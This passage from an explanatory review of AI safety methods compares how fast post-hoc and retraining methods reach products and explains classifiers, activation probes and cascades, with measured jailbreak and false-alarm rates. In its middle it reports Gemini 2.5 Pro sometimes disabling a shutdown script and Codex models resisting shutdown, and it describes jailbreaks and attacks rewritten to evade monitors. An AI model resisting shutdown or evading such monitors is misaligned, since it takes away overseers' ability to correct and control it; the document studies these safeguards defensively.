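| Token-level reweighting for safety | By September 2020 | None clearly documented | More than six years so far | Usually a guiding or reward model |
| **Retraining** | | | | |
| Constitutional AI | December 15, 2022 | March 14, 2023, Claude | 89 days | The main model |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | December 2023, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | About six months | The main model |
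| Deliberative alignment | December 20, 2024 | December 5, 2024, o1 | −15 days | The main model |
| Safe completions | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025, GPT-5 | 0 days | The main model |

These dates don't show that companies adopt post-hoc methods faster. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's two "constitutional" methods, since the same company developed both and published each paper before the product. The retraining method took 89 days to go from paper to product and the filters took 111, a difference too small to mean much. DPO and the 2025 probe designs also took broadly similar times to reach other companies' products.

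Most of the post-hoc methods with a documented product use needed some training, and LinkedIn's re-ranker is the only clear exception. Steering can be entirely training-free, but after more than three years it has no clearly documented product use. The cases therefore support the prediction from Rogers's theory that training-free methods would not spread fast as a group.

### Two biases in the intervals

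The first bias arises because companies decide when to publish. A laboratory can keep a method private until the product is ready, then release the paper on the same day or later, which makes the interval from paper to product zero or negative however long the work took. The zero-day interval for safe completions mainly reflects OpenAI's announcement schedule.

The interval also depends on which document counts as the first description. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1-preview already described a new training approach in which the model reasons about safety rules. If that announcement counts as the first description of deliberative alignment, and o1-preview as the first use, the interval is zero instead of −15 days. Methods that move between organisations are less prone to this problem, because the adopter doesn't control when the inventor publishes.

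The second bias comes from leaving out methods that never reach a product and so have no adoption date. In a hypothetical set of ten post-hoc and ten retraining methods, companies adopt two of the post-hoc methods after three months and eight of the retraining methods after six months, and never adopt the rest. Averaging over only the adopted methods makes post-hoc work look twice as fast, even though after a year companies are using 80% of the retraining methods and only 20% of the post-hoc ones.

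Survival analysis handles this problem by counting an unadopted method as "not yet adopted after so many months" instead of leaving it out. Steering would then count as a wait of at least 40 months. A fair analysis would also include unadopted retraining methods, but all four retraining methods in this table reached products, and many published fine-tuning methods probably never did. A better sample would include all the alignment methods published in a given year and track each one from then on.

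System prompts may be the quickest method of all, but they are missing from the table because a company can write one without any research paper, so there is no publication date to count from.

The table also measures only the time a new method takes to reach its first product. A company that already has a prompt or filter can change it much faster, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 filter. The claim that post-hoc methods are faster is therefore much stronger for revisions than for first adoption.

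### What laboratory researchers say gets used

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can try to interpret. The team had hoped that classifiers built from those parts would perform better on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly did not. It lowered the priority of this work and now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

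Google DeepMind's researchers explain this preference by saying that each added layer of complexity brings another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs, which matters most in production. "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," they write. LinkedIn's choice of its simplest algorithm is consistent with this explanation, as is the adoption of probes, which require training but are simple and need little compute to run.

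*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from the team's own work, in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so the team saw no need for methods that would take more work. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

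Simple methods also compete with each other. One of the researchers behind the Gemini probes writes, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that a language model is usually the better choice for classification. He thinks probes can be better in some situations, especially when speed and cost matter. This helps explain why Google adopted probes for monitoring traffic, where the savings apply to every request.

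First-person accounts have limits as evidence. The DeepMind researchers deny that they changed direction to prove their value to Google and say they have a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check either claim. Their account also covers only one team's decisions and doesn't compare methods that Google adopted with similar ones it rejected. One commenter on the essay objected that focusing on foreseeable benefits steers researchers away from major discoveries, whose uses are often impossible to predict.

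Laboratories' preference for quick results also affects the intervals in the table. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If laboratories choose projects for how soon they can use the results, their published methods will tend to reach products quickly, whether or not the methods involve retraining.

Lindsey attributes the change partly to newer models' ability to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so text-only monitors may miss more. That gives Anthropic a reason to run tools that read activations before they are fully reliable. The team does not yet consider the tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them alongside other safeguards gives Anthropic experience with real traffic, but months of operation would not by themselves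 show that the tools catch the behaviour they are meant to.

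## How filters and probes work and what developers measured in production

A filter or probe can miss a harmful exchange or flag a harmless one. Live traffic provides good evidence about false alarms, because developers can count and inspect the flagged exchanges. It provides much less evidence about misses, because unflagged harmful exchanges are hard to find among millions of ordinary ones in the logs. Developers therefore estimate misses by testing with known attacks.

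### Text classifiers and thresholds

A text classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Developers train it on examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", adjusting its weights until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. They can fine-tune a small language model for this task, since it already handles ordinary language well.

The developer then picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Suppose five harmful texts score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches four of the harmful texts and wrongly flags one harmless text. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lets a second harmful text through. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

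The false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries.

Developers also have to decide which text the classifier checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the answer as it was generated, so it could stop it partway through. Anthropic later replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own.

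### Filters that take a written policy

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harm categories in training, so a company with different rules has to retrain them. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, instead takes its policy as text with each request. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, a request contains instructions on the context and how strict to be, one yes-or-no question, and the content to judge. A typical question is whether the content promotes physical violence.

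The software then keeps only Shieldstral's logits for "yes" and "no" as the next token and applies softmax to those two. If the logits are 3 and 1, the score is e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. The model needs only one pass through the text because it doesn't have to write an explanation. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

A bank could use Shieldstral to answer whether a message is a request for another customer's account details, and later add a question about investment advice, without any training. But each question needs its own run, so longer policies take more compute to apply.

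Mistral did a lot of training to achieve this flexibility. The company converted public safety datasets with incompatible labels into the same three-part format. It also had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each new version broke one policy but not a very similar one. The aim was for Shieldstral to apply the wording of a policy instead of recognising a few familiar categories. Like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral is a trained filter that adopters can use almost as easily as a training-free one.

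That should speed up adoption, but it also gives the adopter more to validate. Each new question in effect creates a new filter, with its own error rates and perhaps its own best threshold. Mistral AI reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size on text-safety benchmarks. Those results don't show how often it would wrongly flag the bank's customers using a question the bank has just written.

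### Linear probes

In the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline for Gemini, the calculation is:

score = average over all tokens of (w · x) + b

Here x is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold.

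Suppose each token has only two activations, w is (1, −1) and b is 0. Three tokens with activations (2, 1), (0, 2) and (4, 1) score 1, −2 and 3. The scores average about 0.67, and the sigmoid of that average is about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the text.

Running a probe takes very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

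Training a probe to work during generation is harder than the formula suggests, because the label usually covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. If a harmful exchange begins with a polite greeting, ordinary training would push the probe to score the greeting as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also weight each position in training by e raised to its score. If a harmful exchange opens with a greeting that scores −2 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage gets more than 99% of the weight, so the probe can score the greeting as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

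### Cascades

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, two thresholds on the probe's score determine which prompts go to a costlier classifier:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful.
- Between the two, a language model decides.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the example text that scored 0.66 would go to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to it and raises the cost.

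Anthropic's version has a single threshold at the first stage. If the probe's score exceeds it, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe never blocks an exchange by itself. The final score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe's score and 0.45 for the classifier's. For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.1 − 0.45, or 0.65.

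Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming (attempts by testers to break a system), their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably inflated the results only slightly.

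A cascade's average compute per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic it receives. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic cuts the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

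OpenAI also relies on probes for screening, though on its internal traffic rather than in a product. It uses a longer cascade to detect misbehaviour by its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. SecurityWeek reports that the activation classifiers check every token the models generate.

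### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

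Cunningham and colleagues then built and tested three newer designs. Their testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. The table gives the added computation as a share of what the older design needed.

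| Design | Added computation, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The final design needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, although newer models and more efficient software account for part of the reduction. Anthropic puts the design's total cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. That fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

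The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table lists a rate of 0.073% for the older design as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. If harmful queries are rare, the number of harmless queries is close to the total, but some of the flagged queries may have been harmful.

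The robustness column is the hardest to interpret. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final design and the earlier cascade is even smaller, and chance could easily explain it. The designs also protected different main models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

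Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a better-equipped group would also fail.

### Gemini's probes and long prompts

Google uses its cyberattack probes in live versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues measured the published error rates offline, using prepared sets of prompts, some from real traffic with personal details removed. The probes check only what users send, not Gemini's answers.

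A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. For example, if 50 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt score 8 each and the rest score −1, the average is about −1. The probe therefore treats the prompt as harmless, although the 50 tokens alone would clearly count as harmful.

The redesigned probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. In the example, the highest average is 8 however long the prompt is. The probe that Google's researchers selected missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

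Taking the highest score instead risks false alarms, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high. One variant that used the highest single-token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, a problem that testing only on attacks would not have revealed.

The selected probe also had weaknesses unrelated to length. It missed about 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter with only a prompt, missed about 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic is less cautious about probes, arguing that attackers find internal activations much harder to manipulate than outputs.

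A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower overall error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the test gives much stronger evidence for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

### Reflection's probe for agents

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because one session can contain hundreds of actions, most of them harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a memory of the session that it updates at every token.

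Reflection trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. Another language model labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of policy questions. Training on chunks instead of whole sessions lets the probe locate the harm, so it can flag a harmful request and then stop flagging once Beam refuses.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model that scored each chunk against a written policy. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, then kept it fixed.

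| Test result | Reflection's probe | Kimi K3 as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's large lead, 93.1% against 72.7%, is on individual chunks. On whole sessions, it is only slightly ahead. The chunk-level lead matters most when the operator blocks one dangerous action and lets the rest of the session continue, because the system must then identify which chunk is harmful. It matters less when the operator ends the session or suspends the account, since one correct flag is enough to trigger either response.

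With only a prompt and no additional training, Kimi K3 found harmful sessions nearly as well as a probe that required a million labelled examples. The probe was better at locating the harm and needed far less computation.

A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for most products, and the probe catches less at a stricter setting. When Alfano and colleagues aimed to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, it caught 80% of harmful sessions and 65% of harmful chunks. It caught about 73% of harmful sessions from actual deployments, compared with 92% of those in Reflection's synthetic data, so a company that had tested only on synthetic data would have expected much better performance.

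The false-alarm rate varied even more. With the threshold fixed at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. It flagged about 19% of the harmless sessions supplied by Gray Swan, a security-testing company, though that estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. Since the rate varies with the source of the sessions, operators would have to measure it on their own traffic.

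Gray Swan's automated attacker had also broken Beam's original safeguards in 8.27% of attempts. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts and found that those the probe would have missed made up only 0.56% of all attempts. The attacker had no feedback from the probe when it made those attempts, so the replay doesn't measure how well the probe detects attacks designed to evade it. Of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, 16 still had at least one successful attempt that the probe missed.

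Running the probe adds little overhead, but the amount depends on the hardware. With Beam on four graphics processors and the probe on a fifth, total output fell by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Because this setup used an extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the original four processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing would be the better choice for an operator short of processors.

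These figures come from held-out tests and a serving benchmark, so they don't establish that the probe protects a live product. Reflection also can't ensure that everyone who runs Beam uses the probe. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the company released Beam's weights on October 16, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines decides whether to add the probe. Reflection provides instructions for adding it to two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

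### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and misses 10. If the filter also flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it raises about 5,000 false alarms a day. At 0.38%, it raises about 38,000.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Staff time at two minutes a flag |
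|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8%, or 1 in 57 | 170 hours a day |
| 0.38% | 90 | 38,000 | 0.24%, or 1 in 423 | 1,270 hours a day |

Even at the lower rate, about 98% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because harmful exchanges are so rare. Improving detection from 90 of the 100 to 99 would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.8% to 1.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

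The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful exchanges, which developers generally don't know. If there were 10,000 a day instead of 100, the same filter would catch 9,000 of them, and about 64% of its flags would be correct. A filter could therefore look precise during a wave of attacks and very imprecise the week after, even if it hadn't changed.

In a cascade, users lose an answer only if the whole system flags the exchange, so they would notice at most a short delay from a false alarm by the probe alone. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day in the example. Nearly all of these would be harmless.

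The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does after a flag. Blocking may be reasonable when 1 flag in 57 is correct and the danger is a weapon that could kill many people. Suspending accounts or contacting the police on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. Anthropic changed Fable 5 so that it now hands some flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them, which makes false alarms less disruptive for users.

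### Who gets blocked

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as chemistry students, biologists and security engineers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems.

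Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in the tests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If 20,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges were harmless security questions, the probe would wrongly flag about 1,340 of them, or 0.013% of all traffic. But an engineer who asked 20 such questions in a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if the mistakes were independent.

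Google's researchers accepted this trade-off deliberately. To choose the threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. An extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counted 25 times as much on ordinary traffic as on security questions. These weights suit a general product, where ordinary users are far more numerous, but a company selling a tool to security teams would want different ones.

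Agents have the same problem because they make so many calls. If a task takes 200 calls and the filter checks each one separately, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% gives the task about a 10% chance of being interrupted. At 0.38%, the chance is about 53%. False alarms within one task are probably related, which would lower these figures, but a rate that seems negligible per query can still interrupt tasks often enough to be a nuisance.

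Complaints from legitimate users would help identify these groups, since the people affected know what they were trying to do. A shadow deployment can't produce complaints, because it doesn't block anyone. The published figures for these systems are counts of flags and refusals, so they don't show how many researchers lost a day's work or moved to another supplier. Even a full record of complaints would miss users who rephrased the question or gave up, and it would include some who were trying to misuse the model.

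### Harms that nobody detected

In the base-rate example, the service misses 10 harmful exchanges a day, but its staff would not know this number. With enough time, they could review the 5,090 or so flagged exchanges and find that 90 were flagged correctly, but the 10 misses would be among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges. A random check of 100,000 of those would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one miss. For a 95% chance, the staff would have to check around 3 million.

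Checking the exchanges that scored just below the threshold is more efficient and would probably find some missed attacks, but it can't find those that scored very low, which the filter handles worst. Using a second model to check every exchange brings back the original problem, because that model also raises false alarms and misses attacks.

The 90% detection rate therefore has to come from tests, and it applies to real misuse only if the test attacks resemble real ones. Reflection's results on synthetic and deployment sessions show how large the difference can be. Red-teaming helps because skilled people deliberately look for weaknesses. It measures how hard the system was for them to break, but it doesn't measure what share of real attackers succeed, since nobody knows how many there are or how hard they try.

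Labelling errors can make the probe look worse or better than it is. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the labelling model had labelled harmless, and many appeared to contain harmful content. Some of the false alarms counted in the 10.8% rate for chunks may therefore be correct detections. The labelling model and the probe may also have missed some of the same harmful chunks, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

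The companies in these studies also chose the test questions, the definition of a serious failure, the thresholds and which results to publish. They have good reasons to measure carefully, since they pay for the computation and failures harm their business, and several of the most unfavorable figures come from their own papers. But outsiders can't repeat a measurement on private traffic, and the companies might never publish results for a safeguard that performed badly in a trial.

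A low flag rate alone could also mean that few people are attempting misuse, that the filter makes few mistakes, or that it misses most attacks. Outside reports, such as a police investigation or a researcher's disclosure, can reveal misses that don't appear in the logs, but only when someone notices the harm and traces it to the model.

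## Controlled experiments on whether the methods hold up

In a controlled experiment, researchers run the same requests with and without a method and know beforehand which answers would count as failures, so they can count failures that don't show up in production logs. Researchers who introduce a method usually report such an experiment, but they also pick the models, test questions and baselines. When other researchers changed those choices, several of the gains shrank, and some methods made answers worse.

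### Prompts in place of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues made an influential claim that prompts can replace fine-tuning, based on URIAL, the prompt with three sample answers. They assembled their own test set and had OpenAI models grade the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 with fine-tuning. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored higher with fine-tuning, at 4.47 against 4.33 with the prompt.

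Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, with each answer scored out of 10. The fine-tuned version had the higher average for all nine base models they covered. The table shows four of the nine.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
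|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The original result held for first answers from the two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported it, but not for follow-up questions or the stronger models. Lin and colleagues had claimed that URIAL can handle longer conversations, but their evidence was a case study without scores. Most of the URIAL figures in the new comparison came from URIAL's own code repository, so careless use of the prompt is unlikely to explain the gap.

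Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature to 0 and added a penalty for repeated words. With these settings and no sample answers, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. The written rules in the prompt made no clear difference. Fine-tuned models scored about the same whatever the settings, which is useful in a product where someone may later change the temperature.

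Better prompts narrowed the gap with fine-tuning but didn't close it. Adding sample conversations with two questions each raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, while the fine-tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more single-question examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

The official fine-tuned models had far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same examples. When the examples were high quality, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Prompting a base model is therefore a reasonable choice for a company with a few good examples and a product that answers one question at a time, but not for the bank's assistant, whose customers ask follow-up questions.

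The correction was slow to reach readers of surveys. More than a year after this retest, Pan and colleagues still cited URIAL as showing that training-free alignment can match or surpass fine-tuning, although they warned that prompt methods generalise poorly.

Most products add a system prompt to a model that is already fine-tuned. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that these models still often fail to follow the system prompt, even when nothing later in the conversation contradicts it.

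*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) measures how much safety instructions in the system prompt help agents, compared with a guardrail that intervenes while the agent works. The table gives the change in benchmark score for four of the six models.

| Model | Safety instructions | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

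The instructions did almost nothing for the three strongest models, perhaps because their training already covered the same rules. For DeepSeek V3.2, the instructions achieved about 70% of the guardrail's gain at almost no cost. The guardrail is the paper's own design, so its lead needs independent testing, but there is no obvious reason to suspect bias in the finding that the instructions worked well on one model and failed on the others.

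### Steering compared with a plain prompt

Papers on steering often compare a steered model with the same model left alone. A product team needs a harder comparison, with prompting, because it could just write a prompt instead. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on two fine-tuned Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tests whether each method can make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions, using 500 concepts for each setting.

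A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The score is 0 if any rating is 0, as when an answer praises the bridge but ignores the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUROC. This is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text containing the concept higher than a randomly chosen text without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

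| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary steering vector (difference of means) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Steering did badly even though Wu and colleagues tuned its strength for each concept. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. With every steering method, higher strengths made the answers less relevant to the instructions. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the ordinary steering vector averaged 0.24 on both.

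Steering also worked unevenly from one answer to the next. An answer with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.239 means that only 12% to 24% of the steered answers had no zero ratings. For prompts, the same reasoning gives 45% to 89%. The vector's average is low because roughly four answers in five failed outright on at least one rating, not because it produced a mild version of the concept everywhere. The ordinary vector's score also depended on the layer. In the 9B model, it was 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

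The table may help explain why companies have put probes into products but have no clearly documented product that relies on steering. The ordinary vector was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the weaker ones for producing it. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well, but its direction was even worse for steering, so a direction can track a concept closely without being the one the model uses to write about it.

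AxBench is a limited guide to safety. Most of its concepts are topics, and many labels describe particular words, while a safety team would want to change traits such as honesty. The fine-tuning also used only 72 examples per concept, so the result does not show that prompts beat a laboratory's full alignment training. Prompts work well on these models only because Google trained the models to follow instructions.

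In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it used poorly labelled features. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

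This shows that the choice of feature matters a lot, but it doesn't show that steering works as well as fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from AxBench's original concepts and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Their topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also found answers on the right topic that the judging model had scored zero, so the benchmark may understate how well some methods work.

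They nevertheless describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research, because researchers can tolerate damage that customers would not. Steering's most practical documented use is in research, where it exposes how a model behaves when it is less aware of being tested.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

An unreliable reward model can make a good language model worse. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) measured this in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* by building artificial reward models with known error rates. They paired these with LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, on a multiple-choice science test. LLaVA alone got 66.1% right when it always gave its most probable answer. A system that only follows a reward model is right as often as the reward model is, so following one with 50% accuracy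 would lower accuracy by 16 percentage points while the reward scores went up.

Their remedy adds a second setting to the tilted distribution:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^α × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the reward, and α controls how much the base model's confidence counts. Suppose the base model gives a right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and the reward model scores the wrong one higher by 1. With α and β both at 1, the wrong answer gets a probability of about 0.64. Raising α to 3 lowers that to about 0.45, so the right answer is again more likely.

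Wang and colleagues choose α and β by testing different values on 200 questions with known answers. In the science test, the chosen values relied on the reward model when it was accurate and on LLaVA when it was not. When the reward model did worse than random guessing, β became negative, because the model's preferences then helped to rule out wrong answers.

A second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of four small models generated up to 200 candidate answers, and each of the four scored every candidate by the probability it assigned to that answer. The remedy combined the four scores using calibrated weights. The table compares the remedy's results with those of the best of several simpler Best-of-N rules, with results averaged over different numbers of candidates.

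| Model writing the answers | One ordinary answer | Best-of-N | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration added 1 to 4 percentage points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Most of the gain came from choosing among candidates, with or without calibration. A single ordinary answer from Phi 3.5 was right more often than the best selection from any of the other three models. A company that already runs Phi to score Gemma's answers would do better to generate the answers with Phi.

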